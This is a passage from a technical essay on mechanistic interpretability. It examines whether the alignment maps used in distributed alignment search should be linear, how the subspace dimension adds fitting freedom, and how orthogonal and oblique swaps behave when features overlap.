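| Days, months | circle | the day or month, $k = 2$ | the day and its strength, if strength is the radius |
| Numbers | spiral | the whole number, $k = 3$ | the ones digit and the tens digit |
| Colours | paraboloid | the colour, $k = 3$ | hue and lightness |
| Tokens in a GRU | shared directions, different magnitudes | the whole sequence | the tokens at each position |

A GRU isn't a transformer, so we can't assume that language models use the same code. But the GRU shows that training can produce a code that no linear alignment map can decompose, which the toy examples in the earlier sections could not show.

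### Whether the evidence is circular

Researchers collected much of the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis with linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, then used the hypothesis to justify those tools. Using that evidence to justify linear alignment maps may seem equally circular.

The worry is only partly right, because linear tools can fail. They sometimes did, as with the colour of Othello stones and the rarer relations that Merullo and colleagues tested. We therefore learn something about a feature when a linear tool succeeds in finding it. Success is uninformative mainly when the sample is small. Yao and colleagues note that if a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a similarity measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps generally can't distinguish any two sets of hidden states.

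The evidence is much weaker on how common linear features are, because linear tools mostly find linear features. If a network encoded a variable much as the GRU does, DAS would yield a low IIA, and a researcher could easily conclude that the network lacks the variable.

The same bias affects the counterexamples. Engels and colleagues found circles by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder. Bhalla and colleagues used principal component analysis, which projects the states onto the few directions along which they vary most. Both methods look for low-dimensional subspaces, so they're good at finding shapes that a linear map can isolate with a larger $k$. Most known counterexamples are of this kind, but that is weak evidence that shapes a linear map can't isolate are rare.

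Lee and colleagues warn that researchers who don't try nonlinear alternatives can't rule out that these would give better results. For alignment maps, a fair comparison would test a small nonlinear map on new values and on an untrained network, since flexible maps can also fit networks with random weights.

Lee and colleagues also propose that anyone who invokes the hypothesis should name the model, layer, feature and data, and say whether the claim is that a linear representation forms or that the network uses it. Without these details, a defender of the weak form can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature wasn't one of the linear ones. Their definition of use includes the DAS swap.

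This makes the hypothesis testable, but it also limits its value as a premise. The general claim that many features are linear doesn't establish that $Y_1$ is linear at layer 12 of a particular model. A DAS experiment on $Y_1$ at that layer tests that specific claim, so the experiment can't also take it as a premise. The hypothesis therefore justifies only an expectation of linearity, which is a good reason to try a linear map first. That expectation is strongest for variables like those researchers have already studied, such as binary concepts in the middle layers of a transformer. If the linear map fails, the hypothesis doesn't help us determine whether the network lacks the variable or stores it in a form that linear maps can't separate.

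## The argument from simplicity

A researcher who can't show in advance that a variable is linear might still prefer linear maps because they are simple. This argument mixes three claims.

- A simple map leaves the computation to the network and doesn't perform it itself.
- A simple map is less likely to fit by chance.
- A simple map gives people an explanation they can use.

Neuroscientists face the same choice when they predict brain activity from features of a stimulus or from the layers of an artificial network, and most use linear regression. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) reviewed the usual reasons for linearity and concluded that few research goals require it. Some researchers use linearity only as a proxy for low complexity, but Ivanova and colleagues would rather measure complexity directly.

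### Measuring simplicity

In one of their examples, we want to know whether an early or a late layer of an image-recognition network better predicts activity in a visual area of the brain. It matters whether the network or the map does the computation, because a powerful map can compute the late layer's features from the early layer's, and both layers would then predict the activity equally well. Description length, the number of bits needed to write the map down, is a natural measure of how much the map contributes.

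But a short map can still perform a computation. The recoding of the four-bit circuit takes one line to write, and it turns one algorithm into another. A linear map can't perform this recoding, so in this case requiring linearity rules out a map that a limit on description length would allow.

Linear maps can do other computations, though. Suppose a layer stores two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in separate neurons, and the next layer outputs whether their sum exceeds 3. We can use the linear coordinates $(a+b,\ b)$. If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (2, 3), replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives the state (4, 1), and the network outputs True, as it does on the source. The algorithm "compute the sum, then compare it with 3" therefore passes every test at this layer, even though the network hasn't added the numbers yet.

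The claim about chance concerns capacity, meaning how many different patterns a class of maps can fit. The easiest way to estimate capacity is to count parameters, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that this assigns the same capacity to a linear and a nonlinear map of the same size, even though the nonlinear one can often fit more. In a textbook example, the sign of $\sin(\omega x)$ can fit any labelling of suitably chosen points by adjusting the single parameter $\omega$. Sample complexity, the number of training examples a class needs to reach a given accuracy, is easier to compare across kinds of map, but it can also miss differences in what they can express.

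None of these measures changes abruptly between linear and nonlinear maps. A linear classifier can fit more arbitrary labels as the number of dimensions grows, so a linear map on a wide layer may have more capacity than a small nonlinear map on a narrow one. The choice of linear map also matters. In *Parasite Features*, adding another linear map to a rotation made spurious pathways more likely, such as one in which the gender of a sentence's subject controls the number of its verb.

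Researchers who trained probes tried several of these measures. According to Sutter and colleagues, some controlled for how much a probe could memorise, some plotted its accuracy against its complexity, and some trained probes to minimise description length. Aryaman Arora and colleagues later applied the control for memorisation to causal abstraction.

There is no agreed measure of how usable an explanation is. In the strictest sense Ivanova and colleagues describe, an explanation is usable if people can read the individual weights of the map. This requires a linear map and named features, such as "faces", and the weights can still mislead if the features are correlated. Nobody reads an alignment map this way, since a rotation of one BERT layer has 589,824 entries. People use the algorithm and a statement of where its variables are, so intelligibility depends mostly on the algorithm. A linear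 map does have a practical advantage, because we can monitor a variable in its subspace with one matrix multiplication.

### Radius and angle

Suppose we already know the plane that holds two variables. $Y_1$ sets the distance from the origin, $Y_2$ sets the angle, and the later layers respond to the exact distance and angle. Polar coordinates separate the variables:

$$r = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2}, \qquad \theta = \mathrm{atan2}(h_2, h_1)$$

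To swap $Y_1$, we keep the base's angle and use the source's distance from the origin. For the base (1, 0) and the source (0, 2), this gives (2, 0). The map is invertible everywhere except at the origin, where the angle is undefined.

No matrix can transfer every change in distance without also transferring the angle, as with the MLP that stores $Y_1$ as the length of its output and $Y_2$ as the direction.

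Once we know the plane, the polar map has no parameters to learn, whereas a rotation within the plane has one and a general invertible matrix has four. Measuring distances from another centre would require two more numbers to locate it.

By all three standards, the polar map is about as simple as a linear one.

- It does compute a distance, but the later layers have to do that too if they use $Y_1$. Choosing the formula from a list of sixteen candidates adds four bits to the description, which is less than a single 16-bit weight.
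- It can't memorise anything, because it has no parameters to adjust.
- Most people find distance and angle easy to picture.

So a map can be simple without being linear.

### Simple nonlinear codes in trained networks

The GRUs that store tokens at different magnitudes are a similar case in trained networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs of several sizes to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. They then tried two ways of replacing individual tokens in the network's memory. The linear method, a version of DAS, learned a rotation and assigned each new coordinate to at most one position in the sequence. The other method learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position, then added the scaled difference between the new token's vector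 and the old one's.

| Neurons | Linear subspaces | Scaled token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Accuracy is the share of replacements after which the network produced the intended sequence. At 128 neurons, the linear method failed even though a rotation has 8,128 free parameters, compared with 4,352 learned parameters for the scaled vectors. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the two terms that determine how the scale changes with position, accuracy fell to 21%, so the learned token vectors alone don't explain the result.

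The comparison somewhat favours the scaled vectors, because the experimenter specifies which token to remove. A complete alignment map would have to read that token from the state. Csordás and colleagues built a probe that does this with 98% accuracy, but a map that includes the probe is much longer than the polar formula.

The magnitude code may also be more efficient for a small network. Storing position as magnitude requires only 30 directions, while a separate direction for every combination of token and position would require about 300 in a 64-dimensional state.

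*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) reports a related code in a recurrent network trained to repeat English words. Each speech sound adds a vector to the state, and this vector shrinks and rotates as the position in the word increases. The paper's formula for the scale has 896 parameters, while the original formula of Csordás and colleagues has 1,024. The new formula replaced sounds more accurately than either the original or linear subspaces, and a control experiment indicated that the advantage came from the rotation.

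The evidence for a polar code in language models is weaker. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, 2024) found that the distance between two words' vectors indicates whether the words are syntactically related, and the direction indicates the type of relation. A probe that used both nearly doubled the performance of one that used distance alone. However, this result describes pairs of words and comes from a probe, so it doesn't show that a swap could change the distance without changing the direction, or the reverse.

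### Simplicity depends on the coordinates

We can only call a map simple relative to some language for describing it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if people examine it before some future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect later emeralds to be green. "Green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

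We can do the same with a hidden state by rewriting the layer to store $r$ and $\theta$ and having the next layer first convert them back. The outputs stay the same. In the new coordinates, the identity map separates the two variables, and the old first coordinate, $r\cos\theta$, is a nonlinear function. Whether an alignment map is linear therefore depends on the coordinates we start from.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares representations through linear maps but doesn't restrict the function that produces the representations from circuits. That function can be arbitrarily complex, so the linear restriction doesn't limit the complexity of the whole comparison. Description length has the same problem because, as Ivanova and colleagues note, we first have to choose how to encode the maps, and that choice acts as a prior.

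The objection matters only when two maps have similar description lengths. A program of fixed length can translate between two general programming languages, so description lengths in the two differ by at most the length of the translator. Converting between Cartesian and polar coordinates takes a very short program, so a change of language could reverse the ranking of a polar map and a linear one. But it couldn't make the enormous lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof short unless the language already contained the table.

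A defender of linear maps can also reply that the architecture supplies the coordinates. Nothing about emeralds favours one vocabulary, but a transformer adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices. Adding two vectors in Cartesian coordinates takes one addition per coordinate. In polar coordinates, the new distance is

$$\sqrt{r_1^2 + r_2^2 + 2r_1r_2\cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2)}$$

Rotating the residual stream's coordinates also keeps every linear map linear, so the same maps are linear in all the coordinate systems that the architecture treats alike.

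This is a good answer to the charge that linearity is arbitrary, but the architecture also applies ReLUs and softmaxes, so a map with two ReLU units has a short description in the network's own terms. RMS normalisation discards the length of the whole state and keeps only its direction. If the architecture determines the language for describing maps, some nonlinear maps are simple too. The architecture also doesn't determine how training combines these operations. The small GRUs stored sequences by magnitude, although GRUs add vectors and multiply by matrices.

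### Judging maps by what they predict

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of admissible maps, but the definition doesn't specify the class. They are inclined to accept it as an analysis of implementation even when the class is unrestricted, and so to accept that, under the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, every network implements every algorithm for its task. They accept this because any such map offers control in principle. An experimenter can set one variable, leave the others alone, and get the result that the algorithm predicts. They suggest reading the theorem's proof as a recipe for constructing such interventions.

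They also consider restricting the maps to those that are "natural", or to those that fit an independent theory of what a state represents. Either restriction would need a justification beyond control and answers to what-if questions, which are all their account of causal explanation requires.

They think a trivial alignment can be a true claim about implementation and still be a poor explanation. They find it hard to see what more than a true claim we could demand if we wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one moment. But we usually want to know what the system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. The task is also often open-ended, so no list of examples defines it.

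They give the example of a child who succeeds at hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child judges whether the items in each pair are the same and then compares the two judgements, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the variable for the second pair didn't represent sameness in general.

For an alignment to support predictions like this, the network has to assign new inputs to the right values of the same variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this is unlikely if the map picks out structures that are foreign to how the system works, and much more likely if the structures are "native" to it. They write that a focus on linear maps "can perhaps be partly motivated in this way", but expect that researchers will also have to deal with more complex geometries. The right restriction may differ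 between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

In their account, simplicity is instead a property of the algorithm. Humans and neural networks both seem to favour solutions that compress their data, so a short algorithm for a task may resemble the one that a network learned. They also suggest that a simpler algorithm may explain more than one that matches the network exactly. If a network misjudges one pair of objects, an algorithm with an exception for that pair fits perfectly, but we can then no longer say that the network misrepresented the pair. Many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it.

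### Whether generalisation could replace linearity

Testing a map on new inputs is a more direct check against chance fits than requiring it to be linear. Nonlinear maps for an untrained language model failed this test when it used new names. But a map can also generalise by doing the computation itself. In an equality task, for example, a map that has learned to compare objects would work on any objects, whatever the network does. Nonlinear maps scored above 80% on an untrained network in the equality task of Sutter and colleagues. The test swaps almost certainly contained new objects, because each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5.

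Geiger, Harding and Icard's standard is stricter because it concerns the network's own behaviour. An untrained network fails the equality task even without interventions, so claiming that it uses the algorithm leads to false predictions.

Their four-bit circuit is a harder case because it and the recoded algorithm both give the right answer on every input. Retraining could distinguish them. Suppose we want the circuit to judge the second pair by a new rule. If it had a variable for that pair, we would only need to change how it computes that variable. But the circuit computes its answer directly from all four inputs, so it would also have to relearn how to combine the two pairs.

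There is some evidence that finding variables helps with prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who located variables in a model and used them to predict its behaviour on variants of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. But Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, so the result doesn't show whether nonlinear maps would predict better or worse.

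Testing for generalisation can't entirely replace the restriction to linear maps, because gradient descent has to search some class of maps before anyone can test the result. A researcher could start with rotations, try small nonlinear maps if those fail, and keep whichever map predicts best. *Parasite Features* recommends this move to more expressive maps, with careful checks for spurious pathways.

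The researcher also has to decide which new cases count. "Green" and "grue" agree on every emerald examined before the date, but someone studying a network doesn't have to wait. They can look for inputs on which two alignments make different predictions and run the network on them.

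## How the dimension of the subspace adds hidden freedom

Requiring an alignment map to be linear does not fix the subspace dimension $k$. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a linear search with $k = 2048$ has about a thousand times as many free parameters as one with $k = 1$. So two linear alignments can differ greatly in how easily they fit the data.

### Counting the choices

In a plane, one angle fixes a line through the origin, so choosing a one-dimensional subspace takes one parameter. In $d$ dimensions, a rotation has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, but many rotations perform the same swap. Turning the axes inside the chosen subspace doesn't change $P$, and neither does turning the remaining axes among themselves. Subtracting both leaves

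$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2} - \frac{k(k-1)}{2} - \frac{(d-k)(d-k-1)}{2} = k(d-k)$$

For $d = 4096$, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, this gives:

| $k$ | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,095 |
| 64 | 258,048 |
| 2,048 | 4,194,304 |
| 4,095 | 4,095 |
| 4,096 | 0 |

An orthogonal map has $k(d-k)$ free parameters for choosing a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. An invertible linear map that isn't orthogonal has $2k(d-k)$, because the directions it changes and the directions it ignores no longer determine each other.

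The number of free parameters is largest when the subspace's dimension is half the model's width, which is the size Sutter and colleagues used in their language models. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model has a width of 1,024, so its linear maps had 262,144 free parameters. They trained each map on a million swaps, or about four per parameter. This may partly explain why linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

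### Fitting arbitrary labels

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to what a search can fit. Thomas Cover proved a more exact result in 1965. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, in general position, which here means that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of ways to split them into two classes with a hyperplane through the origin is

$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

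For $N \le d$ this equals $2^N$, so some hyperplane matches every possible labelling. At $N = 2d$ it matches exactly half of them.

In the plane, a line through the origin can label the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) as positive or negative in all four ways. If we add (0, 1), only six of the eight labellings are possible. Since (1, 1) is the sum of the other two points, when those two are on the same side of the line, it must be there too.

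A hidden layer usually has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If a researcher labels 500 prompts by coin flip, some direction in a 768-dimensional layer will almost certainly separate the two classes perfectly. So separating the classes on a small training set is no evidence that the network represents the variable, even when the subspace has only one dimension ($k = 1$).

A swap has to do more than separate the classes, because the later layers must also respond correctly. Consider the last hidden layer of a network with two possible answers, which answers True when $w \cdot h + c > 0$. After a swap, the score is

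$$w \cdot h_b + v \cdot (h_s - h_b) + c, \qquad v = P^\top w$$

The map affects the answer only through $v$. If the training set contains at most $d$ swaps and their differences $h_s - h_b$ are linearly independent, we can solve for a $v$ that gives every swap any score we choose. Even with $k = 1$, an invertible linear map that isn't orthogonal can produce any $v$ that isn't a multiple of $w$. Such a map could therefore score 100% on the training swaps for almost any algorithm, including one whose answers are random.

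Rotations are more limited because, for an orthogonal projection, $v$ must satisfy $v \cdot v = v \cdot w$, so $v$ can never be longer than $w$. This is one reason to prefer orthogonal maps when the training set is small, although a large enough test set would also expose the problem.

### When extra dimensions add nothing

The same equation shows that a larger $k$ doesn't always give more freedom. Any nonzero $v$ that satisfies $v \cdot v = v \cdot w$ can come from a one-dimensional subspace, the line through $v$. So in the last hidden layer of this network, a rotation with $k = 1$ can produce every pattern of answers that a rotation with $k = 8$ can.

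More generally, suppose the later layers receive the state only through $m$ linear reads. The projections of the $m$ read directions onto the chosen subspace span at most $m$ dimensions, and swapping only those dimensions has the same effect as swapping the whole subspace. This bound is useful near the output of a classifier, but much less useful in the residual stream of a transformer, where the next MLP normally reads almost every direction.

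The results of Geiger and colleagues on hierarchical equality fit this argument. For the algorithm that computes only $Y_1$, DAS scored 0.50 in the third layer at every $k$ they tried. Their brute-force search over windows of neurons reached 0.57, even though the rotations include every such window. DAS minimises a smooth loss by gradient descent instead of maximising IIA directly, so it may miss the best subspace. The search may therefore use only part of the space that $k(d-k)$ describes.

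### Swapping the whole vector

When $k = d$, the only possible subspace is the whole space, and a feed-forward network always outputs the source's answer. Whether this counts as a success depends on the algorithm and on how the experimenter pairs the inputs.

In the hierarchical equality task, suppose $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are each True half the time, independently, in both the base and the source. We write the base's and source's values with superscripts $b$ and $s$. When we swap $Y_1$, the two answers are

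$$\text{network: } (Y_1^s = Y_2^s), \qquad \text{algorithm: } (Y_1^s = Y_2^b)$$

The network's answer and the algorithm's answer agree exactly when $Y_2^s = Y_2^b$, which happens half the time. For the base (A, A, B, C) and the source (D, E, F, F), the network gives the source's answer, False, and the algorithm gives True. Swapping the largest possible subspace therefore scores 50%, which is chance. Swapping nothing also scores 50%, because the base's own answer matches the algorithm's exactly when $Y_1^b = Y_1^s$.

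This result depends on the sampling. If the second pair's relation is the same in the source and the base for 90% of swaps, the whole-vector swap scores 90%. If every source differs from its base only in the first pair, the whole-vector swap scores 100%. An experimenter who uses only such inputs can't distinguish a subspace that holds $Y_1$ from one that holds everything. Sutter and colleagues avoided this by generating base and source inputs in which each equality held half the time.

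With balanced sampling, IIA should rise as $k$ grows to include the whole variable. It can then stay level while the extra dimensions lie in directions that don't affect the later layers, or along which the inputs don't differ. After that it should fall, because the swap starts to copy other variables too.

Geiger and colleagues found a drop of this kind in BERT when they aligned two variables together, one for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. In layer 11, IIA was 0.92 with 128 dimensions per variable and 0.86 with 256. Both figures are training IIA from the best of three runs, so optimisation may also have contributed to the drop.

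### Scores at different sizes

We can use results from the same paper to compare IIA with the number of free parameters. The table below shows two algorithms for each network, each with one intermediate variable. In the relation algorithm, the variable is whether the first pair matches (equality) or whether the first word entails the second (BERT). In the identity algorithm, it is the identity of one object or word. The equality results are for layer 1 and the BERT results for layer 9.

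| Network | $k$ | Free parameters | Training swaps | Relation IIA | Identity IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, $d = 16$ | 1 | 15 | 640,000 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Equality, $d = 16$ | 2 | 28 | 640,000 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Equality, $d = 16$ | 8 | 64 | 640,000 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Equality, $d = 32$ | 2 | 60 | 640,000 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Equality, $d = 32$ | 4 | 112 | 640,000 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Equality, $d = 32$ | 16 | 256 | 640,000 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
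| BERT, $d = 768$ | 64 | 45,056 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| BERT, $d = 768$ | 128 | 81,920 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| BERT, $d = 768$ | 256 | 131,072 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

In the equality networks, IIA for the relation rises with the subspace dimension $k$, while IIA for the object's identity stays at chance. Even the search with the most parameters had 2,500 training swaps per parameter, which left little room for memorisation. The increase probably means that the network spreads $Y_1$ over several dimensions.

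In BERT, even the smallest search had more than four parameters per training swap, and the largest had 13. The scores were again measured on the data used to train the rotation. The identity algorithm also scored 0.93 to 0.96, as we'd expect if the entailment subspace stores the two words themselves. Some of the 1.00 could come from fitting particular training sentences, though having more parameters than examples doesn't prove that the map memorised anything. In this respect, the 0.85 reached with 15 parameters in the equality network is stronger evidence than the 1.00 in BERT.

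Sutter and colleagues reported that IIA also rose with $k$ for one-layer nonlinear maps. Both $k$ and the hidden width added freedom to these maps, so a comparison of linear and nonlinear maps should hold $k$ fixed.

### Letting training choose $k$

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that in standard DAS the experimenter sets the subspace dimension $k$ by hand. It also describes an alternative, Boundless DAS, which replaces the fixed dimension with soft boundaries that training can move. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced this method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023).

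To see how a soft boundary works, give each rotated coordinate $i$ a weight between 0 and 1:

$$h' = h_b + Q\,\mathrm{diag}(m)\,Q^\top(h_s - h_b), \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(i-b)/T}}$$

The number $b$ marks the boundary, and the temperature $T$ determines how sharp it is. Suppose $b = 3.5$. At $T = 1$, coordinate 3 has weight 0.62 and coordinate 4 has weight 0.38. At $T = 0.1$, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, so the operation is almost an ordinary swap with $k = 3$. Because the weights change smoothly with $b$, gradient descent can adjust $b$ and the rotation together. Lowering $T$ during training gradually turns the soft boundary into a hard one.

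The usual DAS loss has no term that favours a small subspace, so the dimension $b$ could grow whenever this reduced the mismatch even slightly. If we add a penalty $\lambda b$ to the loss, increasing $b$ by one lowers the loss only if it reduces the mismatch by more than $\lambda$. Training then favours rotations that put the most useful directions first.

Learning $k$ saves the experimenter from repeating the search at every size. But the size then depends on $\lambda$, and a small $\lambda$ can still give a large subspace. Fractional weights may also create states that no input produces. For example, a weight of 0.5 puts a coordinate halfway between its base and source values. Researchers should therefore round the weights to 0 or 1 before they measure IIA.

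### Controls at the same size

A more direct way to measure a search's freedom is to run it on networks where it should fail. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to randomly initialised networks that performed at chance on hierarchical equality. They kept the input at 16 dimensions and widened the hidden layers. DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA increased once the hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the input.

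They take this as evidence that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The evidence supports this for narrow layers, but less so for wide ones. A wide layer of random ReLU neurons computes many different nonlinear functions of the input, and a linear combination of enough of them can approximate an equality test. So a linear map can find a usable variable that training did not create.

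*CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark by Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts, tests interpretability methods on linguistic tasks in language models. It cites earlier evidence that a variant of DAS has a substantial causal effect even on a randomly initialised model or when the next-token labels are irrelevant to the input. DAS is the only method in the benchmark that trains on the model's downstream behaviour, so it has the most opportunity to exploit such effects.

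To measure this, Arora and colleagues adapted the control tasks that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed for probes. They kept the two classes of input but replaced the correct next words with the arbitrary tokens "dog" and "give". In a gender-agreement task, for example, the method has to make the model produce "dog" for one gender and "give" for the other. They scored each method by an odds-ratio, which measures how far the swap shifts the model's odds from the base's next word towards the source's. A method's selectivity is its odds-ratio on the real task minus that on the control.

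This control measures whether a method can connect a distinction to an output that the model doesn't normally associate with it. The classes stay the same, so the distinction may still be real, and the control doesn't test the freedom that Cover's theorem describes, which is to fit meaningless classes. Shuffling the class labels across inputs would test that. The two controls can give different results, so a researcher who worries about a large $k$ should run both, using the $k$ of the real experiment.

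### Partial variables

Even when $k$ is small and the controls fail as they should, a high IIA doesn't show that the subspace holds the intended variable. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute

$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$$

where each of the three inputs is true half the time. They deliberately used an algorithm whose only variable is $o_5$, and at layer 7 DAS found an alignment with an IIA of about 0.78.

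Suppose the subspace held only $o_3$. If the source's $o_3$ is true, the swap gives the right answer. If the source's $o_3$ is false, the answer is right when $o_1 \wedge o_2$ has the same value in the base and the source, which happens with probability $(1/4)^2 + (3/4)^2 = 0.625$. The IIA would then be $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625 = 0.81$, close to the measured value.

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They connected two inputs whenever swaps between them worked in both directions, then looked for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs were connected. For nearly all inputs in this group, $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was false, so $o_5$ equaled $o_3$. Within the group, a subspace for $o_3$ looks like a perfect subspace for $o_5$.

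A researcher who kept increasing $k$ might have raised the overall score without learning which distinction was missing. Separate scores for each type of swap show the missing distinction. In this example, the failures all occur when the source's $o_3$ is false and $o_1 \wedge o_2$ differs between the two inputs.

### What to report about $k$

An IIA score is hard to interpret without the following details.

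- **The size and how the researcher chose it.** This means $d$, the $k$ for each variable, and whether the researcher fixed $k$ in advance, learned it with a penalty or picked the best of several. If they picked the best, they should measure the final IIA on swaps that played no part in the choice.
- **The number of free parameters and training swaps.** For one variable and an orthogonal map, the number of parameters is $k(d-k)$. The IIA should come from new inputs, preferably with new names or objects.
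- **The IIA at other sizes.** Results at $k = 1$ and a few larger values show whether the variable needs many dimensions. The whole-vector swap on the same pairs shows how much of the score comes from the sampling.
- **The controls at the same $k$.** These are an untrained copy of the network, arbitrary outputs and shuffled classes.

For the equality network with 16 neurons per layer, such a report might give an IIA of 0.90 for $Y_1$ at layer 1 with $k = 8$, using 64 free parameters and 640,000 training swaps. It would also give the IIA of 0.85 for $k = 1$ and the expected score of 0.50 for the whole-vector swap, and note that both DAS scores are the best of three runs on training data.

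## Orthogonal and oblique maps when features overlap

Standard DAS searches only orthogonal maps, although researchers usually call them "linear". The word "orthogonal" can also mislead. In Geiger and colleagues' general definition, the variables' subspaces are at right angles to each other in the new coordinates whatever the map is, but only a rotation guarantees that they are at right angles in the hidden state too. For example, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes orthogonal subspaces but allows any invertible matrix.

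*RAVEL* (2024) and *MIB* (2025), two benchmarks for interpretability methods, save computation by learning only the $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the variable's subspace. With $d = 4096$ and $k = 64$, they learn 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes DAS in the same way. This works because an orthogonal map uses the same vectors to measure a variable and to change it. If the network's features overlap, measuring a variable and changing it require different vectors.

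### Reading a feature and writing it

Suppose the hidden state is a sum of features, $h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + \dots$, where each $v_i$ is a unit vector and $a_i$ is the amount of that feature. With $k = 1$, the two kinds of swap use these matrices:

$$P_{\text{orthogonal}} = vv^\top, \qquad P_{\text{oblique}} = vu^\top \ \text{ with } \ u \cdot v = 1$$

As in the earlier gender example, $u$ reads the feature and $v$ writes it. Both matrices are projections, because applying either one twice has the same effect as applying it once. The orthogonal projection is the special case $u = v$.

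Take two features in a plane, 60° apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The base has amounts (1, 1), so its state is (1.5, 0.87). The source has amounts (3, 0), so its state is (3, 0). Swapping feature 1 should give amounts (3, 1).

The projection $v_1 \cdot h$ is 1.5 for the base and 3 for the source, so the orthogonal swap along $v_1$ adds $1.5\,v_1$ to the base, which gives feature amounts of (2.5, 1). The projection does not give the correct amount of feature 1 because it equals $a_1 + a_2/2$, which includes half the amount of feature 2.

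The reading vector must be perpendicular to $v_2$ to be unaffected by feature 2. The vector $u_1 = (1, -1/\sqrt{3})$ meets this condition and satisfies $u_1 \cdot v_1 = 1$. Its dot product is 1 with the base and 3 with the source, so the oblique swap moves the base by 2 along $v_1$ and gives (3, 1).

If an orthogonal swap used the direction of $u_1$ instead, it would read feature 1 correctly but also write along $u_1$, which changes feature 2.

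| Swap | New state | New amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, along $v_1$ | (3, 0.87) | (2.5, 1) |
| Orthogonal, along $u_1$ | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Oblique, reading with $u_1$ and writing along $v_1$ | (3.5, 0.87) | (3, 1) |

No orthogonal projection of any size gets this right for every pair of inputs. An exact swap of feature 1 needs $Pv_1 = v_1$ and $Pv_2 = 0$. The matrix of an orthogonal projection is symmetric, so

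$$v_1 \cdot v_2 = (Pv_1) \cdot v_2 = v_1 \cdot (Pv_2) = 0$$

which is false unless the features are already at right angles.

### How much overlap a swap tolerates

IIA checks only the network's answer, so a swap can be slightly wrong and still pass. After an orthogonal swap along $v_1$, the amount of feature 1 is

$$a_1^s + \sum_{j \neq 1} (v_1 \cdot v_j)(a_j^s - a_j^b)$$

Suppose the amounts are 0 or 1, the later layers test whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5, and one other feature differs between the runs. The error then equals the overlap $v_1 \cdot v_2$, up to sign. When $v_1$ and $v_2$ are 70° apart, the overlap is 0.34 and every swap gives the right answer. Wrong answers begin when the angle falls to about 60°, where the overlap reaches 0.5.

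Features can overlap less in wider layers. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for $d = 4096$. If 100 other features each differ by one unit, the errors they cause typically add up to about 0.16. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) found that the IIA of orthogonal maps tended to rise with the width of recurrent networks trained to count. They speculate that any two variables are more likely to have orthogonal subspaces in a wider network. But trained features needn't point in random directions, and features that a network uses together could overlap much more.

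### More features than dimensions

An oblique map handles overlap exactly, provided the feature directions are linearly independent, which limits it to $d$ features in $d$ dimensions. Networks may store more than that. Elhage and colleagues popularised the name superposition for this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they trained small networks to compress many features into a few dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. The networks stored about as many features as they had dimensions when most features were active at once, but stored more, along overlapping directions, when features were rarely active.

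A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, rotating perfectly orthogonal features is enough to produce such neurons. DAS can undo this rotation, but it can't undo superposition.

The smallest example puts three features in a plane, 120° apart:

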